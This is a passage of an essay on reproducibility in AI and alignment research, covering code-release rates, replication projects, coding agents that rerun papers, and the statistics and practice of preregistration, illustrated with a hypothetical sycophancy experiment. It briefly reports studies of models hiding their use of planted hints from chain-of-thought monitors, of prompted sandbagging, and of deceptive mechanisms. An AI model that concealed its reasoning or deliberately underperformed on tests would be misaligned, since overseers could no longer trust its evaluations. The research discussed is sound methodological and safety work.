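Consequences are the hardest part to copy. A commenter can ask for the missing baseline, but the post is already public and the trainee may have moved on to another project. A fellowship has more power because it could ask for the check before it accepts the final output or decides on an extension. It would have to penalise false answers rather than embarrassing ones, or trainees would soon learn to write "one" even when it wasn't true.

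Even a perfect check of this kind might improve only the report. The *BMJ Open* trial measured whether authors described their methods, not whether their treatments worked. To make the sycophancy result itself more reliable, the trainee has to go through the list with the mentor while they still have time to run another experiment.

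## Code release: how often it happens and what it lets readers check

Released code lets readers inspect part of an experiment themselves, while a checklist answer gives them only the author's description. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found the shortened stories in the ICLR 2025 experiment by inspecting its released code. Researchers have also adopted code release more visibly than most other reporting norms, although the size of the change depends heavily on how one counts.

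### What conferences ask for

In 2018, NeurIPS let authors upload up to 100 megabytes of extra material, which could include code. Fewer than half of the accepted papers came with code. The following year, the organisers said they expected code but did not require it, and 74.4% of final papers included it. ICML 2019 "highly" encouraged code and promised to consider it when choosing papers. The share of ICML papers with code rose from 36% at submission to 67% in the final versions. Pineau and colleagues concluded that a voluntary policy was enough for the time being.

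The 2019 NeurIPS policy had wide exemptions. It covered only experiments with new or modified algorithms, so it might not have applied to a study of how an existing model behaves. Authors could wait to submit code until the final version, after the reviewers had finished. They could leave out confidential data or commercial software if they explained why. They could also submit a reimplementation instead of the code that produced their results.

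The last exemption makes errors harder to find. A clean rewrite is easier to read and reuse, but it can differ from the original in ways nobody notices. If the ICLR team had released a rewrite that used the full stories, readers could not have learned from it how the team got the published numbers.

Releasing code is still mostly voluntary. NeurIPS encourages authors to upload code, and ICLR has had an optional reproducibility statement since 2022. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, accept that machine learning researchers are not ready for a requirement.

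The usual objections to releasing code are that the data are confidential, the software is proprietary, nobody else could afford to run the experiment, and sharing the code spreads its mistakes. Pineau and colleagues point out that many company researchers managed to submit code anyway. Hicsonmez and colleagues reject two excuses that would come up often in a fellowship: nobody had time to tidy the code, and the person who wrote it has left. They suspect that messy code produces messy results, and think preparing code for release is part of the job even for an intern who stays a few months.

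### How many papers come with code

Authors claimed to supply code with 38.8% of NeurIPS submissions in 2019. According to Magnusson and colleagues, the share falls to 27.7% if we count only claims that at least one reviewer confirmed. The true rate could be higher, since some reviewers may have overlooked a link. In the NLP submissions that Magnusson and colleagues studied, authors claimed to link to code 45.9% of the time, but some answered yes because they planned to release it later. If NLP authors overclaimed as often as NeurIPS authors, the real share was about a third.

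The largest count is by Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*. They used language models to classify 56,800 papers published at five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024, and checked a random sample of 160 by hand. Among papers with experiments, the share with open code rose from 13% to 69%. *Paper2Code* (2025) reports only 19.5% for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2024, because it counted a paper only if the abstract contained a GitHub link.

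| Papers | What counted as having code | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2019, submissions | The authors said so | 38.8% |
| NeurIPS 2019, submissions | The authors said so and a reviewer confirmed it | 27.7% |
| NeurIPS 2019, final versions | The authors said so | 74.4% |
| ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS 2024 | A GitHub link in the abstract | 19.5% |
| Five conferences in 2024, papers with experiments | A language model found open code documented in the paper | 69% |

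These figures don't form a single trend. Coakley and colleagues found that the NeurIPS rate grew by 4.91 percentage points a year from 2019 to 2024. Growth at that pace from 74.4% would have brought the rate to about 99% by 2024, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 69% across the five conferences. The authors' own answers in 2019 were probably more generous than the later count.

It is also unclear how much the conference policies contributed. NeurIPS introduced its checklist and its code policy in the same year, but the share of papers with code had already been growing by 5.04 points a year, and there is no sign that this growth sped up afterwards. At ICLR, growth fell from 4.92 points a year to zero after the conference introduced its optional statement. Coakley and colleagues attribute the long rise to a broader move towards open science. A policy might still have helped sustain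 the rise once the most willing authors were already sharing their code.

Hardware descriptions did increase faster at NeurIPS after 2019, by 11.74 points a year compared with 0.81 before. The checklist asks about computing infrastructure, which an author can describe in one sentence after the experiments are over. The clearest gain in the ARRIVE trial was also in reporting a detail of this kind, the animals' housing. AAAI and IJCAI, two other AI conferences, adopted checklists in 2021 and saw much smaller changes in hardware reporting, so the checklist may not fully explain the increase at NeurIPS.

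More recently, the rise in code sharing appears to have reversed. Hicsonmez and colleagues studied papers from 2021 to 2025 at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and two computer vision conferences. The share with public code fell at all five in 2025, and at two of them, including ICLR, the decline began in 2023. Some authors release code long after publication, so part of the 2025 drop may disappear, but late releases can't easily explain a decline that began two years earlier. Papers with code had more than twice as many citations on average. Hicsonmez and colleagues use this finding to encourage sharing, but note that the code may not be the cause.

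Released code can be hard to use. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025) examined 1,568 code repositories from NeurIPS 2024 papers, 1,008 from ICML and 898 from ICLR. NeurIPS asks authors to include a licence, yet its repositories were the least likely of the three to have one. Without a licence, readers can inspect the code but may not have permission to adapt it for their own experiments.

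### Whether reviewers look

In 2019, NeurIPS asked reviewers whether they had looked at a paper's code. Reviewers noted that a paper came with code in 5,298 reviews. They looked at the code in 2,255 of those (about 43%) and found it useful in 1,315 (about 25%). Looking at the code could mean anything from glancing at the files to rerunning everything. In another 3,881 reviews, the paper had no code and the reviewers wished they had it.

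Pineau and colleagues found these numbers encouraging because conferences had not traditionally expected reviewers to read code. Even so, reviewers didn't open most of the code they knew about. A LessWrong post has no assigned reviewers, so the trainee can't assume that anyone will look at its code.

Code can also affect readers who never open it. In the NLP data, reviewers rated papers that linked to code 0.30 points higher for reproducibility, on a five-point scale, than papers that did not. This was the largest gap for any checklist item, but the two groups had almost the same acceptance rate. The higher rating may be deserved, since authors who share code may also describe their methods better, but it would be misplaced if the link led to an empty page.

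### Working from the paper alone

The best-known evidence on how often readers can reproduce results without released code comes from Edward Raff, who tried to reimplement 255 machine learning papers and published the results in 2019. He wrote his own code without consulting any official version. He counted an attempt as successful if it confirmed at least 75% of a paper's claims, and succeeded with 63.5% of the papers. Clear writing, with full implementation details and useful pseudocode (an outline of a program in plain steps), was the best predictor of success.

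Raff reproduced 85% of papers when the authors helped him, but only 4% when they did not reply. Some of that gap may reflect which authors chose to reply. As Pineau and colleagues explain, authors who knew their results were sound may have been more willing to help. Authors who had lost their code or doubted the result had more reason to stay silent. Large replication projects in other fields have not found a similar benefit from involving the original authors. Better write-ups would solve much of the problem if the authors helped by supplying missing details, but not if silence mostly signalled a weak result.

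Comparisons between papers with and without code have a similar weakness. Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of reproducible AI papers rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Instead of rerunning those papers, they counted how many shared code and data, then applied success rates from an earlier reproduction study by one of them, Odd Erik Gundersen, and others. The earlier team succeeded with six of the seven papers that shared both code and data, and five of the fifteen that shared only data. With so few papers, the 95% intervals for these rates are wide, at about 49% to 97% and about 15% to 58%. Careful authors may also be more likely to share code, in which case requiring it from everyone else would help less than these rates suggest.

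Shared code doesn't always run. Collberg and Proebsting, cited by Coakley and colleagues, could execute the code for only 48.3% of 601 computer science papers that had shared it. They did not check whether the results matched those in the papers.

### The fourteen missing wordings

Suppose the sycophancy trainee posts a repository with the questions, the winning instruction, the 400 saved answers and the scoring program. A reader can run one command and get exactly the numbers in the post, but can't tell from the repository that the trainee tried and discarded fourteen other wordings.

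If the company still offers the model, sending it the same questions again would be a slightly harder test, but the result would still reflect any luck in the choice of questions. New questions would avoid this. With 200 per condition, though, a true drop of ten points could easily show up as three or seventeen, so a reader who found three would have no strong reason to suspect a search.

| What the trainee posts | What a reader can check | What the reader may still miss |
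|---|---|---|
| Saved answers and the scoring program | Whether the counts and the p-value are right | The other fourteen wordings |
| The same, plus code that sends the questions to a model | Whether the drop appears on new questions or another model | The other fourteen wordings |
| The same, plus the prompts, answers and dates of every run | All fifteen results, and how unusual the winner was | Wordings the trainee tried by hand in a chat window |

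The third option takes little extra work if the code saves every run automatically. Fifteen sets of 200 answers make 3,000 answers, which would probably fit in a few megabytes. It is much harder to reconstruct those runs in week eight from memory and overwritten files.

Hicsonmez and colleagues describe the same fault in projects that train models. A researcher trains a model several times and reports the score of the best saved version. This may explain why nobody else can reproduce some results. They also mention researchers who leave difficult examples out of the test, and papers whose code doesn't do what the text describes.

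They propose that authors submit experiment logs, model outputs and scoring code, so that reviewers can check the numbers even when a company won't release everything else. Five experienced reviewers who tried this needed about five minutes for a short script and 45 minutes to an hour for a longer one. The check would catch an arithmetic mistake in the sycophancy post and make an invented result harder to pass off as real. But the logs only have to cover the experiments behind the paper's claims, so the trainee could leave out the other fourteen. The logs would reveal the search only if they had to cover every run of the project.

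### Second Look Research

Second Look Research was set up to do checks that forum readers rarely have time for. Its founder describes the approach in *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*. The team implements a paper from scratch, exactly as written, then investigates anything that looks odd. It checks whether the claims survive a statistical test, whether the effect is specific to one model, whether the authors implemented their baseline properly, and whether the code reveals limitations missing from the paper.

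Reimplementing an experiment from the paper's description and then reading the original code catches more than either step alone. A reimplementation of the ICLR 2025 experiment would have used the full stories and might have given a different result, and reading the original code would then have explained the difference. Rerunning that code would only have repeated the published result.

The founder expects most replications to find no more than two very minor issues. The founder also warns against searching for bad papers, since anyone who looks for them will find some. A failed replication can be the replicator's fault, so the team plans to ask a paper's authors for help, list what it tried and publish the authors' comments if they still disagree.

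The team chooses papers by their influence on debate, how much other research depends on them, how likely they seem to fail, how much time and money checking them would take, and how recent they are. Most trainees' posts would rank low on the first two, so the typical quick write-up would go unchecked. Because the team favours papers that seem likely to fail, the failure rate it finds won't be an estimate for alignment research as a whole.

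One reader asked whether AI companies already replicate important safety techniques before adopting them. The founder doubted it and said that private checks would not help anyone outside the companies anyway.

Second Look ran its first replication fellowship in the summer of 2026. The fellows found that some codebases were incomplete, some used different parameters from the paper, and some researchers had released no code. Writing up a replication could take longer than the engineering. Once the team has a working version, though, testing a new model can take a single command and cost between nothing and about $5,000, depending on the paper. Second Look planned a pilot in which a part-time undergraduate would rerun selected experiments whenever a new model came out.

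A newer model used in these reruns may have been trained on the paper and its prompts, a problem that is less common in other fields. If the model recognizes the scenario, it may behave differently, and the rerun no longer tests quite the same thing. Researchers could keep some test questions private, but then readers couldn't inspect all the evidence.

In *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, one of the fellowship's published replications, Dhoot retested a Google study of whether models admit to using hints planted in a question. The post links to its code and includes the instructions given to the model that scored the answers. Dhoot added a filter that kept only questions the tested model could usually answer without a hint. The filter roughly halved how often one Gemini model followed complicated hints.

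Dhoot also reported the results without the filter, which were close to Google's figures. Readers can see that the new pipeline matches the old result and that the filter causes the difference. With only the filtered figure, they might have blamed the original study. Two sentences in an appendix gave readers this information, which they could otherwise have got from the code by switching off the filter and paying for another run.

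### The Reproducibility Challenge

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge has recruited people to check papers since 2018, when its first edition covered ICLR submissions. Many participants were students doing it as a course project. For NeurIPS 2019, participants from 73 institutions signed up to check 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted, and reviewers assessed 84 of the resulting reports. Pineau and colleagues say few reports gave a simple verdict on whether a paper was reproducible, since most found that some claims held up better than others.

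In 2026 the challenge became an official NeurIPS track, with presentations scheduled for the conference in Sydney from 6 to 13 December. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites successful, partial and failed replications. Studies must first pass peer review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), and they remain in its proceedings, not those of NeurIPS. The deadline for TMLR's decision was 30 September.

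The track gives replicators credit for confirming an earlier result, which the Alignment Journal does not yet do. A student can put a peer-reviewed paper and a NeurIPS presentation on a CV. But the original work must have appeared at a leading machine learning conference or journal since 2025. A team could submit a check of the ICLR paper on misleading models, but not of the sycophancy post unless the trainee first published it at such a venue. Even in this track, NeurIPS "strongly" recommends that authors share their code but does not require it.

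### What coding agents change

Coding agents are AI systems that can read files, install software, run programs and fix errors, which is most of the tedious work in rerunning a paper's code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested two of them on 54 papers. Anthropic's Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.6, fully reproduced every paper whose analysis was in Python, 75% of those in R and 71.4% of those in Stata. OpenAI's Codex reproduced between 25% and 42%, partly because it sometimes failed to run the code. The study suggests that the main obstacle to reproduction may be fragile software set-ups rather than faulty analysis, and that a capable agent can overcome it without human help.

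Machine learning papers are harder to reproduce because an agent may have to train a model first. The best agent in *RECLAIM* (2026), which used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of papers when the authors had released their code, data and trained models, 27% when it had to train the model itself, and 12% when there was no code. These figures are not estimates of how many papers are sound, because stronger models than DeepSeek-V4-Flash exist and a failed attempt may reflect the agent's limits instead of a fault in the paper.

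The gap between 41% and 12% suggests that agents have made code release more valuable. An agent could write new code from a paper's description, but it would have to guess at whatever the authors left out, and a failure would be hard to interpret. With released code, the agent can start from what the authors did. The sycophancy project would be an easy case because it involves no training.

Agents' reports also need checking. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes a procedure tested in twelve runs on four papers. The procedure requires saved records and validation checks for each result, and does not accept an agent's closing message as evidence that a replication succeeded. Someone still has to read those records and decide what a mismatch means, which may be why writing took Second Look's fellows so long.

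Now that code is easier to rerun, checkers can do more, but requirements for authors have so far changed less. The STAI-X conference had an agent audit accepted papers, and the Reproducibility Challenge now accepts studies that use AI tools, but NeurIPS has not made code compulsory. A fellowship could go further with little extra effort by having an agent run each trainee's repository before the final presentation. That would catch missing files and wrong numbers while the trainee could still fix them.

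For the sycophancy project, an agent would be more useful for writing the 1,000 new questions and retesting the winning wording on them. Any reader with access to the model could ask an agent to do this, even if the trainee had never disclosed the other fourteen wordings.

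## Preregistration: the case for it, the objections and the record

Anyone with access to the model can retest the sycophancy trainee's winning wording, but nobody has to. A trainee who preregisters publicly commits to doing that test before running it. The main argument for preregistration is arithmetical.

### What fifteen tries do to a p-value

The trainee's ten-point drop has a two-sided p-value of about 0.036, below the usual threshold of 0.05. A single useless wording has a 5% chance of crossing that threshold, split evenly between apparent reductions and apparent increases in flattery. It therefore has a 2.5% chance of looking like a significant improvement. If the trainee tries fifteen useless wordings and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks like an improvement is

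1 − 0.975¹⁵ ≈ 0.32.

A drop of ten points or more is slightly rarer, at about one in four, because 9.5 points is already enough for significance.

The fifteen tests were not independent, because the trainee compared every wording with the same 200 answers. An unusually high rate of flattery in those answers would make every wording look good at once. With a shared comparison group, the chance of at least one false success is about 18%, still seven times the chance for a single test.

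The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here 0.05/15 is about 0.0033, and the trainee's p-value is more than ten times larger. To pass, the best wording would have had to cut flattering answers from 80 to about 52, a drop of 14 percentage points. The correction works whether or not the tests are independent, but it makes real effects easier to miss. If a wording lowers the true rate from 40% to 30%, a test with 200 questions per condition detects the drop about 55% of the time at the usual threshold and only about 20% of the time at the corrected one.

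A fresh test avoids the correction. The trainee keeps the winning wording unchanged, writes new questions and collects a new comparison group. With only one test, the 0.05 threshold applies, and a useless wording has a 2.5% chance of passing as an improvement. The new estimate also isn't inflated by picking the largest of fifteen drops.

But a trainee can also run several fresh tests and report only the best. With five tests, the chance of a false success is about 12%. Publicly registering one test and its sample size makes the other four harder to hide.

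There is also a philosophical case for giving predictions extra weight. Choi, in *Preregistration and Predictivism*, uses a thought experiment by Patrick Maher in which one person correctly predicts 99 coin flips and another only writes down the results. Both then predict that the next flip will be heads. We would trust the first person more, because 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable method. That reasoning fails if we see only a person's successes, so it helps to have a public record of failed predictions.

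### Vaccaro's template

Vaccaro wrote her template for experiments on how AI models behave. The last column below shows how the trainee might fill it in before the fresh test.

| Field | What the researcher states in advance | The trainee's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Exact version, sampling settings, limits on tokens and retries, date of access | One named version, its temperature setting and the planned dates |
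| Prompts | The full text, word for word | The winning instruction, a plain instruction of the same length, and all 1,000 questions |
| Pilot history | How many prompts and models the researcher tried, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis | Fifteen wordings on one model; this one had the largest drop |
| Primary outcome | The measure, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it | Share of flattering answers; a two-sided comparison of proportions at 0.05 |
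| Exclusions | What happens to refusals and to malformed or filtered answers | Count refusals as not flattering; retry empty answers once |
| Stages | Rules for changing the design after a pilot | If under 10% of pilot answers without the instruction are flattering, use the reserve questions |
| Sharing | Whether and where the outputs and code will appear | A public repository, including the pilot answers |

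The researcher enters an exact version in the model field because a name such as "GPT-4" covers several versions, and a company may change a model without renaming it. If another model scores the answers, the researcher also registers that model's version and its scoring prompt.

The exclusions field can decide the result. Suppose the winning instruction made the model refuse 20 of the original 200 questions. If the trainee counts refusals as not flattering, the rate is 60 out of 200 and the p-value stays at 0.036. If the trainee leaves them out, the rate is 60 out of 180 and the p-value rises to about 0.18. Either choice is defensible, so the trainee should make it before seeing the answers.

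Staged designs let researchers adapt a study using rules set in advance. In Vaccaro's example, a researcher lengthens the context by 500 tokens if accuracy in a pilot falls below 20%, and uses harder questions if it exceeds 90%. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) shows why such rules are useful. Its registered plan specified standard tests of averages, but the models' answers were often at the top or bottom of the scale, so some of the planned statistics were undefined and the researchers had to use other methods.

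Vaccaro also asks researchers to confirm that they haven't started collecting data. If they plan to check a result across several models or prompts, they must list them all and report every outcome. The template can't supply a baseline or rival theory that the researcher hasn't thought of, which was Nanda's problem with the toy network.

Vaccaro's anchoring simulation shows how many choices the template is meant to settle in advance. She combined nine models from three families with three system prompts (a human-like persona, an incentive or neither), three distances between the arbitrary number and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting that number, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. For each, she calculated an index that is zero when the number has no effect and positive when it pulls the estimate towards itself. Human studies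 typically find values between 0.3 and 0.6. Hers ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the number, to above 1.

The total slightly overstates the number of separate experiments, because the two outlier rules are different analyses of the same answers. Each specification used only one estimation question, and results averaged over all five would probably vary less. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring.

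### Objections and replies

Economists John Horton and colleagues argue that these experiments are too cheap for preregistration to help. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they write, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that low costs make registration more necessary, because nothing else discourages the search. She compares it with PROSPERO, a registry for systematic reviews, whose authors can also reanalyse the same literature at almost no cost. The comparison shows that other researchers have seen the same need, but it doesn't show that PROSPERO made reviews more accurate. Cheap, fast experiments do have one clear advantage for the trainee, who can easily run a new confirmatory test, while a medical researcher might need years to run one.

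They also make it easy to run the experiment first and register it afterwards. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) discusses this problem in a dialogue between two invented philosophers. It responds to *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021), which proposed registration questions for several kinds of language research. In the dialogue, Hippocrates has two theories about wounded soldiers. He looks at the patients, sees which theory fits, and registers only that one. Vaccaro's answer is to have researchers report their pilot history. A dishonest researcher can still lie about it, but the lie is then on record, and shared outputs and code may expose it.

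The harm from a hidden search depends on the claim. If the trainee claims only that one wording reduces flattery in one model, a test on new questions is valid no matter how many wordings the trainee tried first. A claim about language models in general is more vulnerable. Someone could search Vaccaro's 2,430 specifications, register one with strong anchoring and confirm it honestly on fresh data. The result would be true of that specification but misleading about the rest. For general claims, Vaccaro suggests registering a range of models and prompts and a rule for combining the results.

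*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stricter safeguard, in which researchers register a test on a model that does not exist yet, so nobody can have searched through its answers. This relies on the observation that results found by searching often fail to transfer to another model. Researchers have to define in the plan which future releases would qualify, clearly enough for an outsider to decide, and what happens if the chosen model can't complete the task. A trainee with eight weeks may not see a suitable release in time. A failed test would also be ambiguous, since a real effect in one model can disappear in its successor.

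*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) uses run records to show that its rules were in place before its results. Each log identifies the version of the code that produced it, and the published release includes a digital fingerprint of every log. Readers can check the order for the released results, but an author could still leave out a run.

Some critics worry that registration would discourage discovery. One of Søgaard and colleagues' two philosophers cites a 2019 study of a multilingual language model, which found that knowledge transferred best between structurally similar languages. The researchers could hardly have listed all their findings in advance. If registration became prestigious, supervisors might also steer students towards safe, confirmatory projects. The other philosopher says he would welcome a bias towards such projects.

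Vaccaro replies that researchers can explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory. Søgaard and colleagues add that researchers should be able to relabel a project when the plan fails. They imagine Ann and Bob, who both expect the same method to outperform the others. Ann finds that a different method performs best and publishes that result as if she had expected it. Bob keeps changing datasets until the method he expected to perform best does so. Ann's account is inaccurate, but Bob's result is worse. If Ann could openly relabel her project, she would have no reason to pretend she had expected the result.

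Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024), in *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research*, call registration "a plan, not a prison". They registered their prompts for having a language model summarise their panel discussion, then found that they needed to add an instruction to label the speakers, and reported the change. They consider registration useful for controlled experiments and performance tests, but are less sure about design work, where the method develops as the work proceeds. Much of Nanda's exploration stage is closer to design work.

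*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports in psychology and neuroscience with 57 ordinary papers. They rated the registered reports as much more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity. However, the comparison leaves out any ideas that researchers dropped because they were hard to register.

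The last objection is that open code already makes these experiments easy to check. Vaccaro replies that released code can leave out approaches a researcher tried and abandoned, just as the trainee's repository could omit the other fourteen wordings. Reviewers rarely have the time and money to find these approaches, whereas the original researcher already knows what they were.

### A registry for AI safety, and acceptance before results

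Aaron Scher considered a registry specifically for alignment research in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*. The proposal combined preregistration with a venue that would welcome negative and neutral results, and ideally guarantee publication whatever the outcome, so that researchers could avoid repeating one another's failures. Scher also thought automated researchers might one day read thousands of small studies, more than any person could absorb, and use them to forecast how AI systems would behave.

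Scher's list of drawbacks was longer. A failed project provides almost no evidence if the people who ran it were incompetent, so the registry would need reviewers, whose time might be better spent elsewhere. Some safety research is private and would never appear. Dangerous research would either become more visible or leave an obvious gap in the registry that a newcomer could fill, although Scher suspected that the same argument would also support conclusions that are clearly wrong. Many researchers would have to take part for the registry to be useful, and writing up failures for a venue with little prestige might not be worth the effort.

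Scher concluded that the idea did not seem very good, given its costs and chances of success, and suggested cheaper alternatives. Respected researchers could publicly encourage others to publish negative results, and funders could offer small grants for writing them up. Scher's conclusion was a judgement, made without cost estimates or a pilot. Most of the costs come from the journal, and a trainee who wants a time-stamped plan can already get one without reviewers from general registries such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted.

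A guarantee of publication requires a journal. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a 2025 guide for neuropsychologists, the journal *Cortex* launched registered reports in 2013 and over 300 journals now offer them. A journal's promise to publish holds only if the authors follow the agreed methods. Later changes to the plan must be minor and need the editor's approval.

The Alignment Journal has no plans to join them. One of its founders considered the idea a low priority, partly because of the cost, but left the final decision to the editorial board. The founder expected foundational and conceptual work to suffer less from publication bias than experimental psychology does, and compared the idea to preregistering numerical work in mathematics. The founder also invited evidence that alignment research has a serious problem with publication bias. The founder's reasoning is fair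 for a journal meant mainly for theory, but it doesn't show that quick experiments with prompts are safe from the same bias.

None of the twenty top-ranked AI journals accepted registered reports when Gundersen checked their submission pages for a 2021 column, though eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data. Some may have changed their rules since. He thought conferences were a poor match because they have a single deadline and a single round of review, and because researchers with a new idea want to publish it quickly. He considered several reasons why AI might not need registered reports and rejected them all. His point about early-career researchers applies directly to trainees, who would get feedback on their design before they run the experiment and could put an accepted study on a CV before the results exist.

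*The pre-registration experiment* (Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, 2020) describes a NeurIPS workshop on preregistration in machine learning where researchers submitted papers without results, so reviewers had to judge the reasoning and the design. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* contains 23 completed papers, so many researchers ran the experiments they had proposed. At least one proposal that earned a talk at the workshop does not appear in that volume.

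The 2021 workshop accepted ten proposals, according to *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, the organisers' website. Authors submitted them by 19 September, heard back on 22 October and had until the following May to report results. A review that long would take up more than half of an eight-week project. The format was workable, but it did not become a regular part of the conference. The computer science bibliography dblp lists no editions after 2021 on its page *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*.

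A lighter form of registration may be enough to prevent some mistakes. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) describes interviews with machine learning researchers who used a short template in a practice exercise. Without the protocol, several of them might have over- or underestimated how well their models would do on new data. This is a direct sign that a plan can change what researchers do, although the study had no comparison group and the exercise was artificial.

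### What happened in psychology

Psychologists have compared registered and unregistered studies several times. If registration limits selective reporting, registered studies should have fewer positive results and smaller effects. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) summarises three earlier comparisons, by Schäfer and Schwarz, Scheel and colleagues, and Toth and colleagues, and adds a new one. The effect sizes are correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

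| Comparison | Positive results: registered / unregistered | Effect size: registered / unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Schäfer and Schwarz | 64% / 79% | 0.16 / 0.36 (medians) |
| Scheel and colleagues, registered reports only | 44% / 96% | Not compared |
| Toth and colleagues | 48% / 66% | Not given |
| van den Akker and colleagues, no registered reports | 69% / 68% | 0.29 / 0.36 (means) |

The first three comparisons fit the prediction, but the fourth does not. Van den Akker and colleagues paired 193 preregistered studies with 193 others on similar topics from the same years. The shares of positive results were almost identical, and the difference in effect sizes was small enough to be due to chance. Vaccaro cites this study to support the claim that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, but the study found no reliable evidence of either.

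Differences in method explain part of the disagreement. Scheel and colleagues looked only at the first hypothesis in each paper, the one authors most want to confirm, while van den Akker and colleagues counted many secondary results in the unregistered papers. The earlier comparisons also included registered reports. In *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found an average effect of 0.18 in registered reports and 0.22 in other preregistered studies. They had only 16 registered reports, too few to tell whether the difference was real.

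Selection is a problem for every row of the table because researchers were not randomly assigned to register. Van den Akker and colleagues point out that those who choose to register may be younger, more conscientious or more worried about questionable practices, and might have reported their results honestly anyway. Researchers may also save registration for hypotheses they doubt, which would produce more null results among registered studies even if registration had no effect.

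The case for registered reports is stronger, though selection affects them too. If ordinary papers reported every test honestly, a 96% success rate would require more than nine in ten hypotheses to be true and studies powerful enough to detect more than nine in ten of the true ones. Choi relays this argument from Scheel and colleagues and notes that other research contradicts both assumptions. The argument is convincing evidence that the ordinary literature is selective, but it is less certain how much of the 52-point gap would close if everyone switched to registered reports.

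The clearest difference in the matched study was in planning. Researchers had calculated the sample size they needed in 55% of the preregistered studies and 23% of the others, and the median samples were 216 and 116 respectively. Registration may have prompted the calculation, or careful researchers may do both. Either way, a trainee would benefit from the calculation, which would show that a test with 200 questions per condition detects a true ten-point drop only about half the time.

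Choi's review of the wider evidence is less encouraging. Researchers often depart from their registered plans, most commonly in how they sample and analyse data. An analysis of the OSF registry estimated that close to half of its preregistrations remain unpublished, about a quarter because the researchers found no clear positive result. The registered plans leave a record of those projects but not of their results. One prominent study claimed that preregistration and other rigorous practices had led to highly replicable findings. Critics noted that it had no control condition and had not preregistered its main causal claim, and the journal later retracted it.

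### Preregistered alignment studies

A few alignment researchers have begun to preregister their experiments. Five searches of the preprint server arXiv in early December 2026, limited to papers since 2025, found five preregistered studies of alignment or safety, all from 2026. The count is incomplete because such searches miss papers that mention registration only in an appendix and plans that never led to a publication.

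| Study | What the authors registered | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) | Four hypotheses, the main analysis and a protocol for a second phase | A different main estimator; no fresh sample or registered tests in the second phase |
| *Alignment Backfire* (2026) | Three of four studies, after an exploratory first one | Some substitute models, recorded in two updates |
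| *IatroBench* (2026) | Eight hypotheses about harmful omissions in medical answers | Pilot data included; several analyses changed |
| *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) | A follow-up to a pilot finding | Nothing, according to the paper |
| *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) | Four of five experiments | The unregistered experiment is labelled as not confirmatory |

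The study of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, comes closest to the fresh test that the trainee needs. A pilot had suggested that models told to sandbag tend to pick answers by their position in the list. The follow-up registered a test of that idea, then ran 24,000 new trials. It gave three models 2,000 questions each, with honest and sandbagging instructions and with the options in two different orders.

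*IatroBench* departed from its registered analysis and listed the changes in a table. The plan was to average scores by scenario and exclude empty answers, but the paper analysed individual responses and gave GPT-5.2's empty answers a score of 4 for omission. Under the original plan, the result for GPT-5.2 would not have been statistically significant (p = 0.08), while the results for the other five models would have been. Treating an empty answer as an omission may be reasonable, but without the registration and the table, readers would not know that the result for GPT-5.2 depended on that choice. The table also shows that 540 of the 785 responses in one set of scores came from a pilot that the plan had excluded.

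The changes in *Safety Under Scaffolding* weaken the confirmatory claim more. The second phase was supposed to use a new sample, but its 600 items were already part of the main dataset, and the researchers did not run the tests they had registered. The paper discloses this in a log of changes, but a reader who saw only the word "preregistered" in a summary would get the wrong impression.

Some researchers record their plans in advance without an outside registry. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) recorded ten hypotheses before scoring and reported every outcome, but acknowledged that no third party had time-stamped the hypotheses. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) recorded the expected direction and range of each main result, with fallback text in case the prediction failed. The researchers stored the plan in their own repository and scored the test data only once. The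 paper lists the outcomes of all thirteen predictions, nine of which came out as specified.

The trainee could copy this procedure in an afternoon. Because authors can alter files in their own repositories, a short form on AsPredicted would add an outside time stamp and take only a few more minutes.
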